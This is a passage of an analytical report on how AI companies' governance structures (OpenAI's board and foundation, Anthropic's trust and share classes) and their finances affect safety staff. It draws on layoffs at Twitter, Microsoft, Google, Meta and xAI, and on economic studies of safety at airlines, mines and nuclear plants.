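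In May 2024, Toner said Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT or about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said two executives had also reported "psychological abuse", and that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. If that fear was real, the letter is a poor measure of what employees thought.

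The role of safety in the dismissal remains disputed. Shear denied that a specific disagreement about safety had caused it. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board. In its March 2024 summary of the findings, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. It said the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board. OpenAI published no full report, and the directors who received the findings held their seats under the deal that had reinstated him. A breakdown of trust can still be a safety problem, because a board that cannot trust what the chief executive tells it about safety reviews cannot oversee them, whether or not it disagrees with him about any particular product.

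Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $44 million, sued in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in April 2026. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether the directors were right about Altman. The judge had ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside the scope of the trial.

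By then the explanation that the board had withheld was largely public, and Altman was still chief executive. This suggests that candour alone might not have saved the directors, although the explanation came two and a half years late, to a different board and a much larger workforce. By staying silent, the directors probably lost any chance of keeping the staff. Microsoft's offer made that loss decisive, because the directors had authority over OpenAI but not over its researchers. The researchers could have continued the same work at a company with no nonprofit board, so even a director who cared only about safety had reason to give in.

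### What replaced the old board's power

OpenAI needed more capital than its old structure could easily attract, and in October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. It had dropped an earlier plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%. But the Foundation appoints every director, so its control does not depend on how many shares it owns.

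The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions and hold back releases. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has less power, because executives may reject its advice. It is unclear whether the committee has ever used its veto. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality.

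Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the new arrangement could fail much as the old one did. He told Gioino that the directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, though he doubts the current ones will do anything drastic. He also said Altman had selected the board. Nearly every Foundation director sits on the company's board too, so most of the people who can block a launch also answer for the company's results.

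The committee's veto has two advantages over the power that the old board used. First, it has outside backing. State attorneys general required the Foundation to focus on safety and security, and Fried expects that OpenAI would have to go back to them to change the 2025 agreement, though he thinks it might do so if the structure made its shares hard to sell. Second, the veto allows a smaller step than dismissing the chief executive. In 2023, a director who distrusted Altman's account of safety reviews could ask more questions or try to dismiss him. A committee that delays one model for a month threatens nobody's job and little of anyone's wealth, so it is much less likely to provoke a walkout.

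OpenAI may soon have public shareholders too. It filed confidentially for a share offering on 8 June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but said it had not decided on timing. According to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026), the company still saw benefits in staying private. Its shares were not yet trading in mid-November.

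### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic began with a different design. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some risky releases, but its main power is to choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a Delaware trust that serves a purpose instead of a set of beneficiaries, with trustees who have no financial interest in the company. At first the trustees chose one of five directors, and they were to gain a second and then a third as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. Growth could therefore automatically increase the trust's formal power, whereas pessimists about prosperity would expect growth to reduce it. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important decisions, which the directors who dismissed Altman say they did not always get.

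Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including the extra shares that its banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) estimates that the company will keep about $117 billion, including money from the private sale. The new charter divides control among five classes of stock.

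| Holder | Vote on general matters | Role in choosing the seven directors |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | None | Chooses four |
| The seven co-founders' company (Class F) | 50.1% | Can decide the other three alone |
| Public and other ordinary shareholders (Class A) | 49.9% between them | Can vote on the same three, but the founders can outvote them |
| Employees other than co-founders (Class E) | Only on certain limited matters | None in ordinary elections |
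| Amazon, Google and other business partners (Class N) | None, except where the law requires it | None |

The filing tells ordinary shareholders that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, but investors bought the shares anyway. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Big investors have fought these structures for years, but the companies they most want to own, usually technology companies, are especially likely to use them. A company can dictate such terms when investors are desperate to buy its shares, but usually not when it needs money to survive. This supports a limited version of the prosperity view, in which a boom gives founders the bargaining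 power to write strong rules, but the founders decide whom those rules protect.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Critics have long doubted that the trust could withstand the shareholders. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, under terms that Anthropic had not published. Before the offering, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, according to the paper by Fried and Idan Reiter that Gioino describes. Fried considers this a strength, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will back down before a dispute becomes ruinous. But a safety researcher could object that trustees who always back down have no more influence than if they had been dismissed.

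In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an October 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed, and loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

The share offering moved the balance of power towards people inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan for employees' shares to act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. OpenAI's staff had no vote in November 2023 and prevailed by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic has now given its staff a formal role in such disputes. This does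 not necessarily help safety staff, who are a small minority of the workforce. If the trust blocked a profitable model on safety grounds, safety staff who supported the decision would need the backing of many colleagues whose savings were in Anthropic shares.

The founders' power also has limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could gain power as founders leave. Public investors would gain power too, because they would then choose the other three directors.

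The trust's majority is also narrower than it looks. One of its four seats carries an additional approval requirement. When loops counted the directors in October, one of the trust's seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. While the seat stayed empty, he would have decided any vote that split the board along those lines.

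Existing trustees choose new ones, which protects them from executives but doesn't guarantee expertise. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other members in October were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists AI safety among the kinds of expertise that trustees should have, but none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Safety staff who took a technical objection to the trustees might first have to explain why it mattered.

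Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation legally allows its directors to be cautious, though Ortutay reports that experts think it also gives them wide leeway in how they measure the benefit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, contrasted this with Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's very high offer merely because they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation can take such doubts into account. The law therefore allows them to side with safety staff at some cost in profit but does not require it.

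### Pressure from investors without votes

After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, before the banks' extra shares slightly diluted both. Neither has a general vote. But Microsoft had influence over OpenAI in 2023 without a board seat, because it could offer jobs to the staff. Anthropic's suppliers have leverage through their contracts, which Zinner notes govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure.

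Cash reserves make it easier for a board or trust to hold out against investors. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026. The $117 billion from the offering would cover them even if every supplier withdrew its financing. A trustee who wanted to delay a model could therefore risk angering Google for about a year. After that, the company would again depend on revenue to pay for its computing.

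DeepMind's founders sold the London laboratory to Google in 2014, and its leaders then spent years trying to negotiate a separate legal structure, arguing that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one. Google already owned DeepMind and covered its losses, so DeepMind had little to offer in return. Its leaders could have resigned, but they would have had to leave their models and computers behind.

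### What makes a formal power hard to override

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the two companies set up an independent board to protect the brand's social mission, and Unilever could not easily remove its members. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli manufacturer. Boycotts followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board by giving the manufacturer permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. It later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company. Fried and Reiter conclude that directors who guard a company's mission can bring about the outcome they set out to prevent, and say the same of OpenAI's directors in 2023.

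Three companies are too few to support a general rule, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have treated safety if its board had never acted. But in both defeats, the opponents got around the board rather than outvoting it. Microsoft offered OpenAI's researchers jobs, and Unilever gave another company the rights that Ben & Jerry's board wanted to withhold. Control of a company's board is easy to get around if the valuable part of the company can move elsewhere. At an AI developer, that part includes the researchers, and no charter can compel them to stay.

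Whether a board or trust can use a power therefore depends a good deal on how much other people would lose. The right to dismiss a chief executive is hard to use because so many people lose something at once. A right to hold back a particular model until it passes a test costs the company some revenue but gives its researchers little reason to leave. That right is even harder to override if changing it requires the consent of someone with no shares in the company, such as an attorney general. OpenAI's committee has such a veto, but most of its members' colleagues at the Foundation also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, but apart from the few releases that need their approval, they have to act through directors they choose. If those directors refuse to delay a model, the trustees' main remedy is to replace them, which is much closer to what OpenAI's board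 attempted in 2023.

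## What happens to safety staff when a company cuts costs, falls behind or changes strategy

A veto over releases does not protect the jobs of the people who test the models. Executives can usually close a safety team, merge it with another or include it in a general layoff without asking the board. A company that is cutting costs may dismiss its safety staff, while executives at a company that has fallen behind a rival may keep them but overrule them. A change of strategy often leaves them with new managers and different work.

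### Layoffs at Twitter and Microsoft

When Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company took on debt with interest of more than $1 billion a year. Musk said the company was losing $4 million a day. About a week after the purchase, he dismissed roughly half the staff. VentureBeat reported that they included the entire machine-learning ethics team, which studied whether Twitter's algorithms were fair and had run a contest for outsiders to find bias in them. Amnesty International USA (2022) said the human rights team was reportedly dismissed too.

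These teams did worse than the company as a whole. But Yoel Roth, then head of trust and safety, wrote that his department, which dealt with abuse and illegal content, had lost only about 15% of its people. The ethics team and Roth's department both worked to prevent harm, and neither sold anything, so cutting staff who bring in no money cannot explain the difference. Advertisers would have noticed the loss of Roth's moderators much sooner than the loss of the ethics team. Roth had reason to reassure advertisers when he gave the 15% figure, and later that month Twitter also dropped thousands of contractors, including moderators.

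The motive may have been political as well as financial. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the ethics team, said that people misread such work as part of a "woke liberal agenda" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2023). The team was vulnerable even before the takeover. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, a favourable profile of the team, noted that Twitter did not have to do this work and that any executive could easily make a case against it. Twitter changed owners and ran short of money at almost the same time, so it is hard to say which led to the team's job losses.

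Microsoft had plenty of money when it closed its ethics and society team. The team helped product designers anticipate harm and, at its largest, in 2020, had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, mostly by transferring people elsewhere in the company. In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team as part of 10,000 layoffs, just under 5% of its workforce. By then it had invested $11 billion in OpenAI. If each of the seven cost $300,000 a year, closing the team saved about $2 million a year, or about 0.02% of that investment.

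Pressure to release products quickly is a better explanation than cost. In a recorded meeting after the October reorganisation, John Montgomery, the vice-president responsible, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he probably wouldn't, because "the pressures remain the same". Microsoft had a lot to gain from moving quickly. It told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

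The team had already lost at least part of an argument over Bing Image Creator. It warned in a memo that the tool could imitate living artists so well that its pictures were almost impossible to tell from their work. It proposed blocking the use of living artists' names and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the memo.

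Microsoft denied that it was cutting back on responsible AI overall. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and told Platformer that its product teams employed more people accountable for following them. In May 2023 the company's president, Brad Smith, said that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. This is a serious answer to the charge that Microsoft had abandoned the subject. But former members of the closed team said that product staff often did not know how to apply the office's principles, and that the team's job had been to show them how. Closing it may therefore have left product teams with less help, even if more of their staff were responsible for ethics.

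### Google overrules its reviewers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had similar chatbots but had kept them from the public, partly because it feared for its reputation. *The New York Times* reported that Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of the release.

In March 2023, according to the same newspaper, two Google reviewers recommended against releasing the company's chatbot, Bard, because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. People familiar with the process said that Jen Gennai, who led the reviewers' group, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the document and added more risks to it. Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested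 Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that another thought its answers about scuba diving could lead to serious injury or death. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a priority. Gennai said a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

Google's case differs from Microsoft's because the reviewers seem to have kept their jobs, though Google's parent company laid off about 12,000 people that January, roughly 6% of its staff, and Bloomberg counted at least three from the responsible AI team among them. The reviewers lost mainly on the release, where the final decision moved up to a few executives, as threat-rigidity theory would predict. If, as Gennai's defence implies, reviewers cannot object to an experiment, a company in a hurry can avoid their objections by calling a launch experimental.

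In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led several public rankings, without the safety documentation that normally accompanies its models. The company said this was because the release was experimental, and it published the first documentation about three weeks later. By then Google was no longer far behind OpenAI, so catching up had not obviously given its reviewers more time.

*Wired* reported in January 2024 that Google was breaking up Gennai's group and moving most of it into trust and safety. But a month later Google DeepMind announced a new organisation for AI safety and alignment, and in May it published its first safety framework. Google was still trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time. A company that is behind may therefore create safety teams and rules while taking risks with particular launches.

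Haste was also expensive. In February 2023, a factual error in an advertisement for Bard contributed to a one-day fall of about $100 billion in the market value of Google's parent. Executives still launched Bard six weeks later, presumably because they thought losing the search business would cost more.

### Meta moves its reviewers, then automates reviews

Meta shifted its focus from virtual worlds to generative AI in 2023. That November, *The Information* reported that the company had split up its Responsible AI team, formed in 2019. Most members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Earlier that year, *Business Insider* had reported that layoffs had left little of the team, and that it had to negotiate at length with other departments before acting on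 its ideas. The reorganisation therefore ended a team that already had little formal power, and may have moved some of its members closer to the engineers they needed to persuade.

Meta's later changes affected reviewers with more power. For years, human reviewers had assessed whether changes to Meta's apps might violate privacy or cause harm, and product teams needed their approval. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions, and that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues".

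In October 2025 Meta laid off some of its risk reviewers, saying automation had reduced the need for them. The same week it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including researchers at its long-established basic research lab, but spared the new team building its most advanced models. Meta's revenue grew by about a quarter that year, so it was not short of money. The division's head, Alexandr Wang, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

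The reviewers' experience shows that a legal duty can keep a review process in place while the company replaces the staff who carry it out. Meta ran many of its privacy reviews because agreements with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to assess risks, but the agreements did not require it to employ a particular number of people to do so. Whether replacing reviewers with software weakens the influence of safety work depends on the software. A program that automatically blocks risky launches could be more effective than a reviewer whom managers ignore, but an engineer who wants to launch can learn which answers produce an approval.

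### Safety at xAI through two changes of ownership

Musk's AI company, xAI, had very few safety staff to lose. It merged with the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that for most of 2025 the AI safety team at xAI, which was meant to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three people. Olson gives the same count.

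xAI changed its strategy in the spring of 2025. Its chatbot, Grok, ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and Musk began pressing staff to increase the number of seconds people spent talking to it. The company released AI companions with sexual personalities. It had previously told staff on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by summer it was training Grok on that material. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could create illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that these staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. This is a common problem after a merger, and the safety staff lost some informal influence because of it.

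Three of the senior xAI employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and Grok's behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. That month xAI gave every X user access to its image editor. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok then produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

Other employees said they had objected earlier. Devin Kim, an engineer, is suing xAI and says it fired him in September 2025 before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports that the state sued on 1 December 2026, alleging that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the company about such images. No court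 has yet ruled on these claims.

The scandal did not immediately hurt the company's business. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. If executives care mostly about growth, an accident that attracts users gives them little reason to consult safety staff. The pressure came from California, Britain and the European Commission, which opened investigations, and xAI restricted the image tool and advertised new safety jobs. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia also sued later in the year, alleging that the company had removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product". The company says it promptly tightened its protections.

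xAI also lost its most senior safety representative when Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The Verge's *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org". Another told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk answered that safety was everyone's job, as it was at Tesla and SpaceX (MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026)). Making everyone responsible can work when mistakes are obvious to whoever makes them, but it works less well when finding a danger takes someone a week of looking.

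But xAI lost almost all its leaders, not only those in safety. All 11 of Musk's co-founders had left by the end of March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026), which put the company's value at $250 billion when it was sold to SpaceX. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left since the sale. Wayt's *SpaceX and xAI* (2026) listed a SpaceX executive, Michael Nicolls, as the new head.

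The new owner, SpaceX, was valued at $2 trillion after its share offering (Gibson (2026), in *SpaceX speeds AI push with strategic hires*). In September it released Grok 4.7 with new safeguards, and said the model had set records on tests of blocking dangerous requests about biology and hacking (Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). These results suggest that someone at the company now has the time and authority to work on misuse, though they don't concern sexual images. Lawsuits, business customers and new managers could each have prompted the work.

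### Are safety staff cut first?

The loss of a safety team in these cases does not by itself show that companies cut safety first. Companies usually protect salespeople and the engineers who keep a product running, so the fair comparison is with other staff whose work won't bring in revenue soon, such as long-term researchers. Few news reports include that comparison.

| Layoffs | Safety or ethics staff | Whole company | Other work that pays off slowly |
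|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | Ethics team: all; trust and safety: about 15% | About 50% | No figure |
| Meta, November 2022 | No figure | 13% | Probability research team: all 50 |
| Microsoft, early 2023 | Ethics and society: all of the last seven | Just under 5% | HoloLens headsets: heavy cuts, no figure |
| Meta, October 2025 | Some risk reviewers, no figure | No figure | Part of about 600 jobs in AI |

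The right-hand column makes it doubtful that executives singled out safety. In Meta's 2022 layoffs, VentureBeat reported, the company dismissed a whole machine-learning research team called Probability, even though seventeen of its members worked on chip design and compilers and nine on ranking and recommendations, which could have helped Meta's main business. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Lays Off Employees from its AI Ethics Team* (2023) noted that HoloLens, Microsoft's augmented-reality headset division, "took the first hit", weeks before the ethics team closed.

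The result also depends on which employees count as safety staff. Suppose Twitter's trust and safety department had 20 times as many people as its ethics team. If the ethics team lost everyone and the department lost 15%, the two together lost 19%, far less than the company's 50%. Microsoft's rate also falls when more employees are counted. The last seven members of its ethics and society team all lost their jobs, but if the company kept all 129 of its full-time responsible AI workers, it cut about 5% of the total, close to the rate for the whole company. That calculation leaves out the roughly 23 people who had already left the team, most of them by transfer, and doesn't show whether the remaining 129 had as much say over products.

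Small teams make the pattern look stronger than it is. A company that wants to cut 10% of a department of 500 can dismiss 50 people and keep the department, but it will often close a team of seven altogether. Suppose ten companies each have three small ethics or safety teams, and each team has a one-in-ten chance of being closed. On average, three of the 30 teams will close, and the chance that all of them survive is about 4%. Reporters will write about the closures and seldom about the other 27 teams. For example, Recruiting News Network grouped the cuts at Twitter and Microsoft with others at the streaming site Twitch, but a list of companies that made cuts doesn't show how many companies kept their safety staff.

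The evidence better supports the narrower claim that executives first cut safety work that nobody outside the company demands. Twitter dismissed its ethicists but kept most of its moderators, and Microsoft closed the team that questioned designs but kept the office that writes its rules. Meta is an exception, because it automated much of its reviewers' work even though that work had legal backing.

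Some companies strengthened safety while they were behind. Google DeepMind did so with its new organisation in 2024. Anthropic did so more deliberately. For years it had far fewer customers than OpenAI, and it offered businesses its reputation for safety as a reason to choose Claude. A smaller company can gain more from standing out than from copying the leader, so its safety staff can make a commercial case for their work. But Anthropic still loosened its promise to pause, and it was not short of cash, since investors kept funding it.

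No leading AI developer has yet gone through a long funding shortage. Microsoft, Google and Meta were very profitable when they made their cuts, and xAI could draw on Musk's fortune and later on SpaceX. Twitter was short of money, but it did not build frontier models. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, ran low on cash in 2024, replaced its chief executive and cut about a tenth of its staff, but new investors rescued it within months. Ethics workers told Ahlawat and colleagues that economic pressure made product teams less cooperative, and a funding shortage at OpenAI or Anthropic might have the same effect. Unlike in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, a company might also stop training new models to save money. It would then need fewer risk tests, so its evaluators could lose their jobs while the danger they were hired to measure grew more slowly.

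## Company finances and safety in other industries: the statistical evidence

Airlines, factories, mines and banks have been through long shortages of money, which leading AI developers have so far avoided, and economists have compared these industries' finances with their safety records. Most of this research counts accidents or injuries, so it can test the three views only indirectly. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, come closest to measuring staff influence directly, because they recorded the rank and pay of risk managers at American banks.

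### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She tested whether an airline's operating margin, roughly the share of revenue left after operating costs, predicted its accidents in the following year. She used the previous year's margin because accidents are expensive, and a crash could otherwise make it look as if low profits had caused it. Her model treats accidents as rare random events:

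expected accidents = departures × exp(b × margin + other factors).

The other factors include the year, the average length of flights and the airline's experience. Rose estimated b at −0.97. The predicted effect of a 7.6 percentage point rise in the margin, a typical variation in her data, is about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. Profit was a minor influence compared with some others. Alaskan airlines, for example, had about three and a half times as many accidents as comparable airlines elsewhere.

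The estimate is 1.8 times its standard error, slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the estimated link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it harder to explain the link by saying that some airlines have good managers, who both make money and prevent crashes.

The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in her sample, and she found no clear effect among the largest. Accidents were too rare to show whether the groups differed, so she also looked at reported incidents (hazards that stop short of an accident) at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents among small airlines, but higher margins were associated with more incidents among large ones. Incident reports are a poor measure of safety because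 a careful airline may report more of its own mistakes.

Rose suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or that federal inspectors might watch them more closely. If access to money explains the result, the richest AI developers might also keep up their safety work through a bad year. These developers might not do so if the explanation is closer inspection, since no agency inspects AI models as thoroughly as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects airlines.

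According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Accidents were therefore most likely close to the goal, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether managers reached it. Rose's model could not have detected this pattern because it assumes that extra profit always pushes risk in the same direction. If AI companies behave like these airlines, safety staff have most reason to worry in a quarter when the company is just short of a revenue target.

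### Cash windfalls and workplace injuries

Companies with a lot of debt might have more injuries even if the debt doesn't cause them. Heavy machinery, for example, injures people and is good collateral for loans. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) tried to separate cause from correlation by using injury records that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. They matched these to the accounts of 2,251 listed companies from 2002 to 2009, which gave them 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces.

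Cohn and Wardlaw first compared each workplace with itself over time. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries rose by 5.6% the next year. This is larger than earlier estimates of the effect of a government inspection that ends in a fine, although a big rise in debt and a single inspection are hardly comparable. Debt in later years did not predict injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries were driving companies into debt. The amount of cash a company held made no clear difference in this comparison.

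Cohn and Wardlaw then looked for events that had changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress temporarily let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave those with profits abroad more cash. When credit became scarce in 2007 and 2008, companies whose loans happened to fall due had to find the money elsewhere. When oil prices rose, oil producers had more cash to spend on their other businesses. For each event, they matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how their injury rates changed.

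| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those of companies with profits abroad | 8.7% fewer | Result weaker when they paired workplaces within the same industry |
| Credit crunch, 2007–08 | Those of companies with much debt due within a year | 11.9% more | The two groups' injury rates had already been moving differently |
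| Oil prices, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% fewer for a rise in cash | Only 19 companies |

The percentages are for a very large change in yearly cash flow, equal to about 15% of a company's assets. The foreign profits in the tax holiday averaged about 4% of assets, and the corresponding fall in injuries was about 2.4%. The effect matters to the workers concerned, but it is modest. The three tests have different flaws and involve largely different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

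Cohn and Wardlaw also estimated, very roughly, that each injury reduced a company's value by about $99,000, through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other costs. If they are right, companies short of money were cutting safety work that would have paid for itself. They attribute this to the benefits of safety work arriving slowly and being hard to demonstrate to investors. The same is true of much alignment research, which supports the prediction that a company in financial trouble would cut that research before the filters that customers can test.

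Lenders can add to the pressure. Loan agreements usually set financial conditions, and breaking them gives the lender more say in how the borrower runs its business. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety for ordinary employees worsened after such breaches, and attributed this to lenders' demands for lower costs. This partly confirms Cohn and Wardlaw's finding, and also suggests that companies in trouble become less safe partly because lenders gain influence over their decisions.

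### When a boom makes stopping more expensive

The best evidence on booms suggests that they reduce safety, although the evidence above favours the view that prosperity strengthens it, or at least that financial trouble harms it. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examined American metal mines, using short-term changes in world metal prices that the mines could not have caused. When prices rose, injury rates rose substantially and mines broke more safety rules.

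A copper mine that stops for a day to repair a conveyor loses a day's output. If the price of copper doubles, that output is worth twice as much, so the manager has more reason to put off the repair. The higher price also brings in cash that could pay for safer equipment. Charles and his co-authors separated the two effects. Events that gave mines more cash without making output more valuable reduced injuries, as Cohn and Wardlaw would expect. But when prices rose, injuries rose too, because the incentive to keep producing outweighed the extra cash.

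The two sets of results are consistent. Cohn and Wardlaw studied the non-oil workplaces of oil companies, which received money from the oil boom but had no extra reason to hurry. A boom in demand for a company's own product also gives it a reason to hurry. This parallels the argument that delay costs an AI company more as its sales grow, and the mining results give that argument better statistical support than anything yet available from AI companies.

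It also suggests that the source of the money matters. An AI company whose sales double is like a mine when copper is expensive, and its safety staff may have larger budgets but less time. A grant with no conditions would be more like the tax holiday. Money from investors falls between the two, because it relieves a shortage but usually comes with expectations of growth.

Mining is an imperfect comparison for AI companies, especially on speed, because miners get hurt while digging, so more digging can mean more injuries per week even if the mine is no more careless. Measuring injuries per hour worked corrects for part of this, but tired or newly hired workers may also have more accidents per hour. The rise in safety violations is therefore the more useful finding for AI companies, since it suggests that managers also became less careful.

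### Nuclear plants under profit-seeking owners

A stronger profit motive does not always make a company less safe. From the late 1990s, price-regulated American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold power in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. She found that several measures of safety improved after the sales, and that the reactors also produced more electricity.

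Her explanation, in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), is that managers in a competitive market have a financial interest in avoiding incidents. A reactor that shuts down in an emergency has no power to sell. Safety and output therefore depend on much of the same work, such as maintenance and operator training.

The improvement is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods, and found that the sales had a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect was statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. The more cautious conclusion is that the sales did not make the reactors noticeably more dangerous, which still counts against a simple version of the pessimistic view.

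But neither result can isolate the effect of the profit motive, because a sale changed both management and incentives. The reactors also remained under a federal safety regulator. In an LSE (2014) article, Hausman cautioned that many reactors were ageing and that some might have trouble staying profitable, so the findings may not hold for a plant near the end of its life.

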